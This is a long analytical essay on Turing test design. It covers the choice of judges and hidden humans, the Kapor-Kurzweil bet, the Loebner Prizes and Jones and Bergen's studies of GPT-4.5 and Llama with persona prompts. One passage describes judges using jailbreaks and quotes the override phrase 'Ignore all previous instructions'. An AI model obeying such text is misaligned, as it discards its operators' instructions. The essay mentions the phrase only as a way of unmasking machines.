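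French accepts this consequence. He tells a story about islanders who have never seen any flying animal except seagulls, and who certify that something can fly only if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters and bats fail. In his view, the imitation game likewise tests for human intelligence shaped by a particular culture, and is of little use as a test of intelligence in general. He doesn't think organisers could fix this by banning subcognitive questions, because questions about jokes, poems and analogies draw on the same associations. French therefore shows how powerful a demanding judge might be, but also how an expert could catch a machine for lacking human associations even if it is intelligent.

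### A bet that needed a judge

*Turing’s Brainchild*, an introduction to Turing's 1950 paper, compares the test to the net on a basketball hoop, because it turns unreliable judgements into indisputable results. That is only true once people have agreed on the judges. The software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had a financial reason to agree in 2002, when Kapor bet that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 and Kurzweil bet that one would. Kapor and Kurzweil's *Bet 1* (2002) sets the total stakes at $20,000, which go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

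The rules, which Kurzweil (2002) published in *A wager on the Turing test*, put a committee of three in charge. Kurzweil or his nominee takes one seat, and Kapor or his nominee takes another. These two choose a third member to represent the middle ground. If they can't agree, the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, chooses. The committee then picks three judges and three hidden humans. The judges mustn't know the hidden humans personally or by reputation.

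Each judge interviews the computer and the three humans by text message, spending two hours with each. That makes eight hours per judge and 24 hours in all, compared with five minutes in Turing's forecast. The humans must try to respond in as human a way as possible, but both they and the computer may invent a life story.

The computer must meet two conditions to pass. First, at least two of the three judges must call it human. Second, when each judge ranks the four players from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three humans. For example, if the judges rank the computer 3, 2 and 4, its median is 3. If the humans' medians are 4, 2 and 1, the computer meets the second condition because its median is higher than two of theirs.

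The ranking is useful because it forces the judges to compare the computer with the people. Without it, the computer could pass because the judges were guessing. Suppose they know that exactly one of the four players is a machine but can't tell which, so each judge picks one at random. Each then has a three in four chance of calling the computer human, and the chance that at least two of the three judges do so is about 84%. A judge who calls everybody human would make the first condition even easier to meet.

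The rules don't describe a suitable judge. Kurzweil notes that Turing left the judge's sophistication open, and then leaves it to the committee's "best judgment". Kapor's side benefits from demanding judges and Kurzweil's from lenient ones, so the third committee member may have the deciding vote. The committee must also follow Turing's 1950 paper on anything the rules don't cover, which favours an average judge. But the interviews last two hours, long enough for an average person to try many of Dennett's questions or for a prepared one to work through French's list, so the test is demanding whoever the judges are.

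A test session must include at least three trials, each with its own interviews and votes. The rules also don't specify whether the computer has to pass one, most or all of them, which could easily decide who wins.

When Eugene Goostman fooled a third of its judges in 2014, Kapor didn't have to pay, according to The Daily Dot, because the conversations had lasted only five minutes. Kurzweil wasn't impressed by the chatbot, and *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he expected a long period of dubious claims that computers had passed. The bet's deadline is the end of 2029. Jones and Bergen's three-party result can't settle it, because their games were also limited to five minutes and the bet's committee didn't choose the judges.

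### Most people, or anyone at all?

Suppose 90 of every 100 people do no better than chance against a certain machine, while the other ten are right in 90% of games. Judges drawn at random will be right in 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 90% = 54% of games. In a test of a few hundred games, an experimenter could easily mistake that for chance. A panel of the ten good judges would be right in 90% of games against the same machine.

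The 54% describes how people in general react to the machine, and the 90% shows that somebody can tell it from a person. An experimenter who wants to know whether a machine could pass unnoticed among the public needs ordinary judges, and the result will go out of date as people become more familiar with machines. To claim that nobody can tell the difference, the experimenter needs the best available judges, with time to prepare. Even then, if the machine succeeded, that would only show that those judges couldn't tell, whereas one judge who is reliably right over many games would refute the claim.

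## Which human should the machine be compared with, and what should that person be told?

Even the best judge has to compare the machine with a person, and that person needs fuller instructions than Turing gave. He wanted them to help the judge, probably by telling the truth. In *What Role Does the Hidden Human Play in the Turing Test?*, the computer scientist Robin Hill asks whether this person may lie, refuse personal questions, dismiss a sum as silly, or sulk and say nothing. Hill also asks whether they can win or lose.

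### How the instructions change the judge's task

Whether the hidden human may lie matters because judges look for contradictions, such as a player claiming to have grown up in Leeds and, three messages later, in Cardiff. If hidden humans have to tell the truth, they might still seem to contradict themselves in one game in 50, through typing errors and misunderstandings. If the machine does so in one game in five, a contradiction is ten times as likely to come from the machine as from the human. But if hidden humans may invent a life story, they might contradict themselves in one game in ten, and a contradiction is then only twice as likely to come from the machine.

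Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah have organised several large Turing test events in Britain. Their hidden humans were free to give false information, according to OpenMind's *The Future of Human-Machine Communications*. Their paper *Effects of lying in practical Turing tests* examines how lies and true statements, by both people and machines, affected the judges at a 2012 event.

Permission to refuse also helps a weak machine, since "I'd rather not say" fits any question it can't answer. But a hidden human who had to answer everything would behave oddly. In *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test*, a dialogue by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, one speaker imagines a man who pretends to be a woman and is so eager to convince the judge that he answers blunt questions most women would find too personal. A real woman told to answer every question would look the same to the judge.

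A judge who sets sums can learn from how long a person takes and what mistakes they make. Ruth, the polite nurse, might spend half a minute on an addition and get it wrong, while Tom might tell the judge to buy a calculator. Both reactions are human, but only Ruth's gives the judge a time and an answer to compare with the machine's.

The hardest question is whether the hidden human should try to win. Hill argues that a person who just tells the truth and has no stake in the outcome adds nothing. The judge presumably already knows how people answer questions, and needs help with the machine. A useful hidden human would have to work out how to thwart the machine, perhaps by criticising its answers or by practising against a computer beforehand. But Hill expects any objective to lead to manoeuvring, so the judge would no longer see how people normally talk.

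Hill probably underestimates the passive person. Judges are often wrong about how people answer questions, and in a three-party test even Ruth's dull replies give the judge a real example of how a person answers. She would still help much less than somebody who tried. Hill also suggests a version in which neither hidden player knows about the test, as when a teacher reads a student's essay. That would remove the manoeuvring, but a person who doesn't know there is a judge can't try to help the judge.

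### The first Loebner Prize, 1991

The 1991 contest that Block refereed was the first Loebner Prize. Its sponsor, Hugh Loebner, had offered $100,000 for a program that could pass a full Turing test and a smaller annual prize for the best entry. The psychologist Robert Epstein directed the contest and describes it in *Parsing the Turing Test* (Epstein, Roberts and Beber, 2009).

The organising committee rejected Turing's arrangement of one machine and one person because it couldn't find a fair way to choose the people. Each program would have needed its own hidden human, and a program with a dull partner would have had an advantage. The committee decided that no amount of prior testing could match the people closely enough. Instead, every judge talked to every player, one terminal at a time, and ranked them all by how human they seemed.

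This let the committee compare the programs fairly with each other, but the choice of people still mattered. A program would pass if its median rank equalled or beat that of any one hidden human, so it only had to match the least convincing person in the contest. A single stiff or eccentric person could make that standard very low.

The committee thought that programs would be hopeless in an open conversation, so it gave each player one topic and required the judges to keep to it. The programs' topics included Burgundy wines, dry martinis and romantic problems. The committee considered using children as the hidden humans in the early years, and debated whether the hidden humans should pretend to be computers. It told the hidden humans to communicate naturally. Epstein calls this instruction consistent with Turing, although it did not tell them to help the judge.

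Peter Seibel (1992) reports in *Turing Test, Etc* that forty people answered a newspaper advertisement for English speakers who could type. At the interview they chatted with ELIZA on a laptop with no wires attached, and more than half thought they were talking to a person. The committee chose ten applicants without expertise in computer science as judges, including a car mechanic, a hypnotist and a teacher. Faulty equipment then eliminated two of the four hidden humans, leaving two people and six programs.

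One of the two was Cynthia Clay, a writer who had answered the same advertisement and whose topic was Shakespeare's plays. She often quoted long passages. Three of the ten judges classified her as a machine, at least one reasoning that no human "would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare". Her messages also appeared in bursts instead of letter by letter, which suggested a computer. Nearly every judge asked for her favourite play, and she named a different one each time to entertain herself. This confused the spectators, who could follow all her conversations, but each judge saw only one answer.

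First-hand accounts disagree about some of the numbers. The figure of three judges comes from Epstein and from *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994) by Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist who refereed in the hidden humans' room. Seibel, who interviewed Clay, gives two, as did Epstein in a 1992 message that Shieber quotes. Seibel also ranks Clay as the most human player, but Epstein and Shieber both put her second to Lisette Gozo, who talked about women's clothing. Three judges and second place seem likelier, since the two officials, Epstein and Shieber, agree on both in their full accounts.

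Shieber says the conversations lasted about seven minutes, and Epstein says about 13. Each player had to talk to ten judges in turn, so the contest needed at least ten rounds, or 70 minutes on Shieber's figure and 130 on Epstein's. The time stamps on the extracts they print span 104 minutes, which favours Epstein's figure unless there were long breaks.

The winning program, a version of ELIZA, fooled half of the ten judges. Seven judges called Clay human and all ten called Gozo human, so the program was 20 percentage points behind one hidden human and 50 behind the other. If faulty equipment had also excluded Gozo, the program would have looked much more human even though its replies were no better.

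### Shieber's criticisms

Clay's expertise might have worried the judges less if they could have asked her about something else, such as her job or her lunch. Shieber thinks the limit on topics was incoherent as well as artificial. One judge asked Clay why people called the politician Mario Cuomo "Hamlet on the Hudson". The referees looking over her shoulder weren't sure whether the question was about Shakespeare or politics. She answered "His brooding" and changed the subject back to Shakespeare. Shieber argues that restricting the subject doesn't restrict the task. Withdrawing money from a bank is a limited task that a machine can perform, but a conversation about finance can lead almost anywhere.

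After the contest, Shieber asked Joseph Weintraub, who wrote the winning program, how he would have unmasked it. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, and then suggested asking the same question several times. Both methods broke the ban on tricky questions, so even the program's author couldn't think of a permitted way to expose it.

Shieber also found a fault in the scoring. Judges drew a line through their rankings to separate people from machines, and the committee had told them there were at least two of each. Once only two people remained, a judge who placed Clay among the machines had to place at least one program among the humans. Epstein replied that two judges had ignored the instruction and called only one player human, and that the instruction could have forced a mistake in just two cases. But judges took a program for a human only eight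 times, so two forced mistakes would be a quarter of the total.

Shieber's broader complaint was that the prize came too early. He imagined a yearly prize for human flight, founded in 1492. The first winner has springs on his shoes, and every later competitor builds bigger springs, because nobody can invent the wing in a year. In *Why a Loebner Prize*, Loebner replied that a yearly contest leaves time for long-term work, since there is always another contest. This doesn't really answer Shieber's worry that an annual reward would favour quick tricks over slow research.

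Dennett, who chaired the committee, defended the contest because he expected it to teach people something about social psychology, though little about AI for a long time. Shieber objected that nobody had designed it as a controlled experiment, and Clay's case supports his objection. Her knowledge and her bursts of text both made her look like a machine, so no one can tell how much each contributed.

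The organisers of the Loebner Prize contest eventually dropped the limit on topics. Loebner (2003) calls the limit a "horrible rule" and asks how, without it, the contest differs from the exercise Turing described. One difference is that Turing gave the hidden human a single task, while the contest's instructions to its hidden humans kept changing.

### Trying to be the most human human

By the fourth contest, in 1994, Epstein no longer told the hidden humans to communicate naturally. The writer Charles Platt, in *What's It Mean to Be Human, Anyway?*, recalls him telling five of them to work very hard to convince the judges. They would also compete with each other for a "most human human" award, and Epstein warned that the press might hear who had come last.

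Platt was an officer of a cryonics organisation, which arranged for people to be frozen after death, and he chose cryonics as his topic. A judge began by asking how it differed from cryogenics. Platt felt he couldn't give a human-sounding answer to such a dry question, and that a burst of emotion would look false. Then he realised irritation was a human response and decided to play it up. When another judge asked what cryonics was for, he said he wanted to wake up in a future where people no longer asked stupid questions. He won the award and credits his success to being "moody, irritable, and obnoxious".

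Platt had expected the winner to be Linda Tontini, a friendly local journalist whose topic was the Rolling Stones. She came last among the humans, and three judges took her for a program. When a judge asked her to complete the line "I can't get no", she replied with the title of a different Rolling Stones song. Platt thought a judge who missed the joke would take her for a malfunctioning program. He knew the answer to another question she was asked but did not tell her, because she was his rival as well as his colleague.

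No program fooled the judges in 1994, so the rivalry didn't affect that year's verdict. It could have under the 1991 rule, which let a program pass by matching any one hidden human. Any advantage Platt gained by being rude wouldn't have made it harder for a program to pass, because the program would only have had to match Tontini.

Platt's success also suggests a risk in comparing machines with trained competitors. A machine that loses to somebody who insults the judge may have lost to a performance most people would never give. Brian Christian, another winner of the award, used a method closer to Turing's idea of helping the judge. He explains in Smithsonian's *Man or Computer?* that he filled his replies with personal details and paid as much attention to style as to content. None of the judges took him for a computer.

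The instructions were different again in 1996. Salon's *Machine Language* (1997) is an account by a woman who was the only hidden human among five programs that year. Loebner told her she would be ideal as long as she followed one rule: "Don't try to be a computer." The next year's hidden human was a woman who played pool with Loebner. Because the 1996 contest had only one hidden human, the judges were comparing the programs with her alone, and nobody could know how typical she was.

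When a judge takes a hidden human for a machine, Warwick and Shah call it the confederate effect. In *Human misidentification in Turing tests*, they examine transcripts of such cases from an event at Bletchley Park on 23 June 2012 and look for the causes partly in the judges' own strategies. Judges' later accounts of their games may also be unreliable. In *Hidden interlocutor misidentification in practical Turing Tests*, Shah and Warwick (2010) accuse the philosopher Luciano Floridi and his students of inaccuracies and false conclusions. Floridi's group had judged nine of the 96 games in the finals of the 18th Loebner Prize.

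These mistakes are too common to ignore. In 1991, judges were wrong in three of their 20 verdicts on people (15%) and eight of their 60 verdicts on programs (13%). In a three-party test, each mistake about a person would also have given a machine a win.

### Eugene Goostman and the missing boy

The organisers who declared in 2014 that Eugene Goostman had passed relied on a misreading of Turing, but the chatbot's persona, a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, would be a problem whatever the pass mark. If someone claiming to be an adult native speaker misunderstands a simple question or abruptly changes the subject, the judge has reason to suspect a machine. A boy writing in a second language might do either, and he also has an excuse for not knowing about politics, work or anything that happened before he was born.

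Programmers had presented their programs as children before. One of the 1991 programs posed as a seven-year-old girl, and a judge took it for human. Shieber asks who could fail to give a child of seven the benefit of the doubt. According to *Human-Computer Conversation*, the program that won the 1998 Loebner Prize posed as a 14-year-old girl stranded on a desert island.

Epstein was fooled by a persona of this kind, though not in a contest. In *From Russia, with Love* (2007), he describes exchanging messages for nearly four months with "Ivana", who wrote poor English. He finally sent her a line of gibberish, much as Weintraub had suggested in 1991, and received another long letter about her mother. Epstein admits that he had wanted to believe in her, but he also thinks that successful programs often work by setting low expectations. AIBRT, a research institute, lists a letter he wrote to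 *The Guardian* in the week of Eugene's success, titled "Claims that the Turing test has been passed are nonsense".

A persona only works if the judge believes such a person might be taking part. In a contest where all the hidden humans are adults who tell the truth, anybody who claims to be 13 must be a machine. According to OpenMind, Warwick and Shah told their judges that children might be among the hidden humans, which made Eugene's story more credible. Judges would also have needed to know how many children to expect. If there are equal numbers of people and machines, and one hidden human in 20 is a child while one machine in five claims to be, a player who claims to be a child is four times as likely to be a machine as a human.

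The obvious remedy is to compare Eugene with real Ukrainian boys of 13 who write English as a second language. If judges in a two-party test called Eugene human in 33% of games, real boys in 60% and adult native speakers in 90%, Eugene would be 57 points behind the adults. But the boys would also be 30 points behind the adults, so much of Eugene's gap would have nothing to do with being a machine. The 27 points between Eugene and the boys would be the fairer measure of how well it imitates a boy.

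Matching could also make the test harder for the machine. If the judge knows that both players claim to be Ukrainian schoolboys, clumsy English no longer favours either of them, and the judge can ask about things that such a boy would know. A judge who speaks Ukrainian could switch to that language, which might make answering easier for the boy and much harder for the program.

However, matching lets the programmer choose whom the machine has to resemble. In the early 1970s, the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby tested PARRY, a program that imitated a patient with paranoia. Psychiatrists read transcripts of conversations with PARRY and with real paranoid patients, and did no better than chance at picking out the program. The comparison was well matched, but Shieber points out that such patients often give irrelevant answers or none, as weak programs also do. He calls the use of a persona to excuse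 bad replies "PARRY's finesse".

Weizenbaum mocked the experiment by announcing his own model of an autistic child who never responded to anything, which ran on an ordinary typewriter with no computer attached. A matched test couldn't have told the typewriter from such a child, even though the typewriter did nothing. So a real boy would be the right comparison for the claim that Eugene writes like a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. But the 2014 announcement was that Eugene had passed the Turing test, and for that claim it should also be compared with people whose mistakes can't be excused by youth or by writing in a second language.

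### Four possible hidden humans

A machine's success supports a different claim for each kind of hidden human it is compared with. In the table, success means that judges can't tell the machine from those humans.

| Hidden human | Suitable instructions | What the machine's success would support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random adult | Answer truthfully and help the judge | It passes as an ordinary adult from the population sampled | Bored or unhelpful people make success easier |
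| Matched peer | Answer truthfully as a person of the kind the machine claims to be | It passes as that kind of person | The programmer can pick somebody easy to imitate |
| Trained competitor | Use any permitted method to be recognised as human | It can compete with people who are good at proving they are human | A machine may lose to showmanship |
| Specialist | Answer questions in the field as fully as possible | It passes as an expert in that field | Lay judges may mistake knowledge for a sign of a machine |

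Random adults are the best choice for a claim about people in general, but an experimenter needs many of them, since one or two may be as unusual as Clay. These adults also need a reason to make an effort. Rewarding them for each correct verdict by the judge would suit Turing's version better than a prize for the "most human human", because it gives them a reason to help the judge without making them compete with each other.

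A machine with a narrow persona should be compared with both random adults and people who fit that persona. If it does as well as the people who fit the persona but much worse than the random adults, it is a good imitation of an unusual person. If it does worse than both groups, the persona was only an excuse for poor replies.

Trained competitors are useful for testing the strongest claims. Doing about as well as Christian would be more impressive for a machine than beating five people who had answered an advertisement. But a machine that lost to him might still pass easily when compared with people who had never practised.

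When the hidden human is a specialist, the judges need to know the subject. Clay's quotations looked like a machine's to people who couldn't imagine anyone knowing so much Shakespeare, but an actor or a scholar would probably have met people like her. To lay judges, a program that knew less about Shakespeare than Clay could have seemed more human than she did.

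## What happened when the same models faced two groups of people?

The 1991 contest had only two hidden humans and ten judges, so one woman's knowledge of Shakespeare could change the result. Jones and Bergen had 284 people in their five-minute three-party games, too many for any one of them to affect the result much. They ran the experiment twice, with the same machines but different people, and every machine had a higher win rate the second time.

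### Two groups and six machines

The first group was 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego, average age 21, who took part for course credit. After analysing their games, Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 158 people, average age 39, from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight games in random order, four as the judge and four as the hidden human. Nobody found out between games whether a verdict had been right.

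Six machine players took part. GPT-4.5, from OpenAI, and Llama 3.1 405B, from Meta, each played in two versions, one with the persona prompt and one with the plainer prompt. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, had only the plainer prompt, and the sixth player was ELIZA. Each judge met both players with a persona, either GPT-4.5 or Llama without one, and either GPT-4o or ELIZA, so each player with a persona played about twice as many games as each of the others.

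| Machine | Wins among students | Win rate | Wins online | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 74 of 107 | 69.2% | 111 of 147 | 75.5% |
| Llama with persona | 49 of 108 | 45.4% | 90 of 139 | 64.7% |
| Llama without persona | 14 of 53 | 26.4% | 33 of 70 | 47.1% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 18 of 65 | 27.7% | 32 of 76 | 42.1% |
| ELIZA | 11 of 60 | 18.3% | 20 of 73 | 27.4% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 9 of 54 | 16.7% | 18 of 71 | 25.4% |

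The machines won 175 of 447 games among students (39%) and 304 of 576 online (53%), so judge accuracy was 61% among students and 47% online. UC San Diego's account of the study, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, describes the students as performing "slightly better", which understates a gap of 14 points.

Changing the participants affected Llama's win rate about as much as changing the prompt. The persona prompt raised it by 19 points among students and 18 points online. Moving from students to online participants raised it by 19 points with the persona and 21 points without it. The persona helped GPT-4.5 much more than Llama, raising its win rate by 41 points among students and 33 points online.

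### What counts as a pass?

Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if its win rate wasn't significantly below 50%, so a machine failed only if it won too few games for the judges to have plausibly been guessing. They also tested whether each machine did significantly better than 50%, which they admit nobody had required before. GPT-4.5 with a persona did so in both groups, although Temtsin and colleagues had found the opposite with an older model.

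Llama without a persona shows that the verdict can depend on the group. If judges had guessed at random in its 53 games among students, it would have won about 26.5, give or take 3.6. It won 14, which is more than three times that margin below 26.5, so it failed. In its 70 games online, random guessing would have given it about 35 wins, give or take 4.2. It won 33, well within the range of chance.

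The 70 online games were too few to show that Llama without a persona was less convincing than a person, but they don't show that it was as convincing either. Its 33 wins are consistent with a true win rate anywhere from about 36% to 59%. At 36%, judges would correctly pick the human in nearly two games out of three. To show that a machine's win rate is close to 50%, an experimenter needs an equivalence test, with the largest acceptable difference fixed in advance.

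Failing with one group but not the other also doesn't prove that the groups differed, since two similar win rates can land on either side of a threshold. That takes a direct comparison of the win rates. The gap between 26.4% and 47.1% is about 21 percentage points, and its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is about 9 points. If the groups were the same, a gap at least this large would turn up in about one in 50 experiments.

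That calculation is too optimistic because it treats every game as independent evidence. If Anna is easy to fool, we learn a lot about Anna from her four verdicts and much less about people in general. The same is true of four games with Tom as the hidden human. The significance figures that Jones and Bergen report match a calculation that makes the same assumption, so they have this problem too.

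The standard error of the overall 14-point gap can be roughly corrected for people playing more than one game. Suppose that any two verdicts by the same judge have a correlation of 0.2, and so do any two games with the same hidden human. With four games per person in each role, the variance of the results is 1 + (3 × 0.2) + (3 × 0.2) = 2.2 times as large as it would be with independent games. The 1,023 games then give only as much information as about 465 independent ones. The gap is 2.9 standard errors instead of 4.3, which is still hard to explain by chance.

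The result for Llama without a persona is less secure. No judge judged it more than once, but the same hidden human could have been paired with it several times. If this made the variance even one and a half times as large, the 21-point gap would no longer be statistically significant by the usual standard. The evidence that the machines as a whole did better online is therefore stronger than the evidence about any single machine.

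### Could the judges detect anything?

Judges identified the human in 82% of ELIZA's games among students and 73% online, so most of them must have been paying some attention.

Spotting ELIZA is easy, however, and a judge who can do it might still fail to recognise a more capable machine. GPT-4o's results are more reassuring, because it writes far more fluently than ELIZA but won only 22% of its games across the two groups, compared with ELIZA's 23%. Judges could therefore recognise a modern language model when its prompt didn't give it a character to play.

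Some of the judges who picked ELIZA as the human had reasons for their choice. One wrote "I don't think AI would be so rude", and another noted that ELIZA was sarcastic. They were used to modern chatbots being polite and helpful, and ELIZA is neither. The judges at the 1991 contest couldn't have made this mistake, because such chatbots didn't exist yet.

### Better judges or more recognisable humans?

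Everybody played both roles, so replacing the students with online participants changed the judges and the hidden humans at the same time. If the machines' win rates differed between the two groups, nobody could tell which change was responsible.

The students may have been better judges, or they may have been easier to recognise as human, perhaps because they wrote in a livelier way. They may also have been no better in either role but had more in common with each other. A student can ask about the latest slang or a good place for lunch on campus, and another student will probably know the answer. Jones and Bergen suggest that this shared knowledge may explain the students' higher accuracy.

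Mixed games, with one student and one online participant, could have separated these explanations. Llama with a persona won 45% of its games when the judge and the hidden human were both students, and 65% when both were online participants. The table gives the win rates it would have had in mixed games if only one explanation were true.

| Reason for the students' higher accuracy | Student judge, online hidden human | Online judge, student hidden human |
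|---|---|---|
| Students are better judges | 45% | 65% |
| Students are easier to recognise as human | 65% | 45% |
| Students have knowledge in common | 65% | 65% |

Jones and Bergen ran no mixed games, so their results fit all three rows. They also fit a combination, such as students being slightly better judges and slightly more recognisable.

The incentives and the machines' prompts also differed between the two groups. Students earned course credit, and online participants earned money. Jones and Bergen added current psychology courses to the prompts for the games with students, and the rate of pay to the prompts for the online games. This gave the machines some of the knowledge that people in each group shared, though a list of courses wouldn't help much with questions about other things, such as lunch.

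Both players with a persona did better online than among students, even though the persona was of about the students' age. Online participants were nearly 20 years older on average, so a slangy young internet user might have stood out more to them. Perhaps students were quicker to notice when the slang was wrong, or perhaps online judges thought that a young person was unlikely to be a machine.

Students also asked more about logic and mathematics, while online participants asked more about emotions and more often invited a player to say something taboo. Students were more accurate than online participants with all but one type of question. Jones and Bergen take this as a sign that students judged better whatever they asked. But the same pattern could appear if the students who played the hidden human gave more recognisable answers.

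Changing only the judge can make a large difference to how often the hidden human is identified. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, gave AI systems 557 pairs of conversations from these games and had them pick the hidden human in each pair. The original judges had been right in 55% of the games. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, was right in 78%, and GPTZero, a commercial detector of machine-written text, was right in 89%. The hidden humans' messages were the same for every judge, so they can't explain the differences.

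The same method could help compare the two groups. If GPTZero were also more accurate on the students' conversations than on the online ones, the students' success couldn't be entirely due to how they weighed the answers, because GPTZero would have scored both sets of conversations. Their success might still be due to the questions they asked, since a good question produces a more revealing transcript.

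### What the judges asked

Most judges behaved more like Anna than Ben. They made small talk in 61% of games, asking about the other player's day, job or home. In half the games they asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences, and in 19% they asked directly whether the player was human. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, although Turing's sample questions include arithmetic and chess.

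Judges were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a jailbreak, a message meant to make a language model abandon its instructions. "Ignore all previous instructions" is a common example. Weintraub had suggested in 1991 that typing gibberish would expose his own program. But few judges tried either method, and those who did may have been better at the game anyway.

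Questions about the weather and about human experiences were among the least useful. No machine has ever been in love, but language models learn from what people write, and people have written a great deal about love. Being asked what it feels like is therefore probably easier for a machine than for a shy person with five minutes to type.

Judges also had to explain their verdicts. In 27% of games they mentioned linguistic style, such as a typing error, and in 23% they mentioned how the conversation went, such as one player repeatedly avoiding questions. Others said they could "just tell". The most accurate verdicts relied on how directly a player handled questions or on something the player didn't know. This supports Ben's method of distrusting whoever knows all the obscure facts.

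### Did experience with AI help?

Jones and Bergen asked participants about their age, their education, their knowledge of language models and how often they used chatbots. None of these predicted accuracy consistently across the two groups. Students who thought they had done well usually had, but online participants' opinions of their own performance did not predict their accuracy. Gender, the number of games played and beliefs about how intelligent AI is were related to accuracy among online participants but not among students.

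Some of these relationships are probably accidental. Testing about nine characteristics in two groups should produce roughly one result that looks significant by chance. Jones and Bergen therefore have good reason to ignore a result that appears in only one group.

Experience may still make a difference. Each judge gave only four verdicts, each on a different machine, so a judge's score could only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Ben, who is right 80% of the time, would still score 50% or less in about 18% of sets of four games. With scores this unreliable, a real advantage for experienced judges could easily go unnoticed. The students were also too close in age to show much about the effect of age.

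### How can a machine seem more human than a person?

Across both groups, GPT-4.5 with a persona won 185 of 254 games, or 73%. Judges identified the real human in only 27% of these games, well below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4.5 must have fitted their idea of a human better than most of the real people did.

Suppose a judge expects people to be brief, casual and slightly bored, marks each player out of ten for fitting this description, and picks the player with the higher mark as the human. GPT-4.5 gets 7 in every game, but people's marks vary. Tom might get 9, Ruth 5 for her polite replies, and somebody like Clay 2 for quoting Shakespeare. If 73 in every 100 people get less than 7, GPT-4.5 wins 73% of its games, even though it would lose to Tom every time.

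Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) had found something similar with GPT-4. They showed transcripts of Turing test conversations to two language models and to people who hadn't taken part in the conversations. Both the people and the models judged the most successful version of GPT-4 to be human more often than they did the actual humans. The people were also less accurate than the judges who had held the conversations, perhaps because readers can't ask follow-up questions.

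GPT-4.5's win rate of 73% is awkward for a test of whether judges can tell two players apart. Judges who were guessing would have picked it in about half the games, so they must have been responding to some real difference, even though they drew the wrong conclusion from it. A judge who faced only this machine and always chose the player who seemed less human would identify the human 73% of the time.

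Jones and Bergen acknowledge that a machine which does significantly better than people could be said to have failed. They answer that people differ too, and that if two people competed, one would probably seem more human than the other. This is a good reason not to require exactly 50%, but it also means GPT-4.5 was more like an unusually convincing person, such as Platt in 1994, than an ordinary one.

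The comparison also favoured the machine. Jones and Bergen chose its persona prompt after trying five prompts and seven language models, so both players with a persona had already been through a selection process. The hidden humans had not, and they were given no persona. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to act like an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. An experimenter could test this by giving the persona prompt to half of the hidden humans.

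Without the persona, GPT-4.5 won only 36% of its games, even though the researchers had told it in the prompt that it was in a Turing test and had to seem human. Bergen says in UC San Diego's account that the models can appear human-like but may be less able to work out how to do so. The people who wrote the persona prompt told the model how to seem human, so they deserve some of the credit for its wins.

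Jones and Bergen argue that a machine can't win through superficial tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than half of the real people it meets. But their results suggest that slang is more powerful than this implies. Judges cited style more often than any other type of reason for their verdicts, and adding a persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. A machine still has to hold a sensible conversation, which ELIZA can't do, but for one that can, a style that judges like may be enough to beat most people.

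### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Five minutes is a short time to question two players, so Jones and Bergen ran another experiment with a 15-minute limit. They recruited 205 people through Prolific, and each played two games as the judge and two as the hidden human. Nobody could end a game early. The median conversation had 22 messages, nearly three times as many as in the five-minute games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen replaced it with GPT-5 and kept the persona prompt.

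GPT-5 won 89 of its 150 games (59%), Llama with a persona won 84 of 151 (56%), and ELIZA won 16 of 95 (17%). Both language models passed by the study's criterion. GPT-5's win rate was also above 50%, with borderline statistical significance.

The extra time may have helped the judges a little. Llama's win rate with a persona was nine points lower than in the five-minute online games, and ELIZA's was 11 points lower. Chance could explain either drop, but both are in the expected direction. GPT-5's 59% is also well below GPT-4.5's 76% online, but this doesn't show that GPT-5 was the worse imitator. The time limit and the participants had also changed, and Jones and Bergen had chosen the persona prompt before GPT-5 was in the experiment.

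In the five-minute games, judges who spent longer with ELIZA were less accurate, probably because judges could end these games whenever they liked. Those who recognised ELIZA at once probably stopped early, and those who were unsure used all their time. The 15-minute games avoid this problem because they all lasted the same time, and in them the number of messages made no difference to accuracy.

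No students took part in the longer games. If students did better than the online judges because of their shared knowledge, another ten minutes might have helped them considerably, since they could have asked about many more lecturers, buildings and lunches.

### Newer models

Jones and Bergen published their study in May 2026 but had deposited the data from the five-minute games by April 2025. None of the models they tested is among the strongest today. GPT-4o is a stronger model than ELIZA but failed to beat it, so a newer, stronger model wouldn't necessarily win more often. Judges' ideas of how machines write have probably changed since then too.

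Three-party results on newer models are scarce. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, asked people to tell apart a human's and a machine's written answers. The judges did better than chance but found GPT-5 harder to detect than GPT-4. However, they only read a pair of answers about a short story and couldn't ask questions.

The judges in *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) did hold live conversations, but the machine had to imitate a particular person. The researchers built it from a language model and ten years of messages by one of the paper's authors, and the judges were 20 of that author's friends and colleagues. In each game, the judge chatted with two players in the same chat room and had to say which was the author.

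In ten games, the machine competed with a friend who was also pretending to be the author, and judges picked the machine in seven. In another 20 games, it competed with the real author, and judges correctly picked the author in 13, an accuracy of 65%. With only 20 games, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%, a range that includes the 50% expected from guessing. The friends who judged may have been unable to tell the machine from the author, or they may have been able to recognise the author most of the time.

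## Why did another careful test reach the opposite result?

At the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, judges identified the machine in 36 of 37 three-party games (97%). Jones and Bergen's judges did so in only 27% of their games with GPT-4.5 and its persona. The results differed by 70 points even though both groups of researchers planned their tests carefully and meant to run the game Turing described.

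### The Canterbury games

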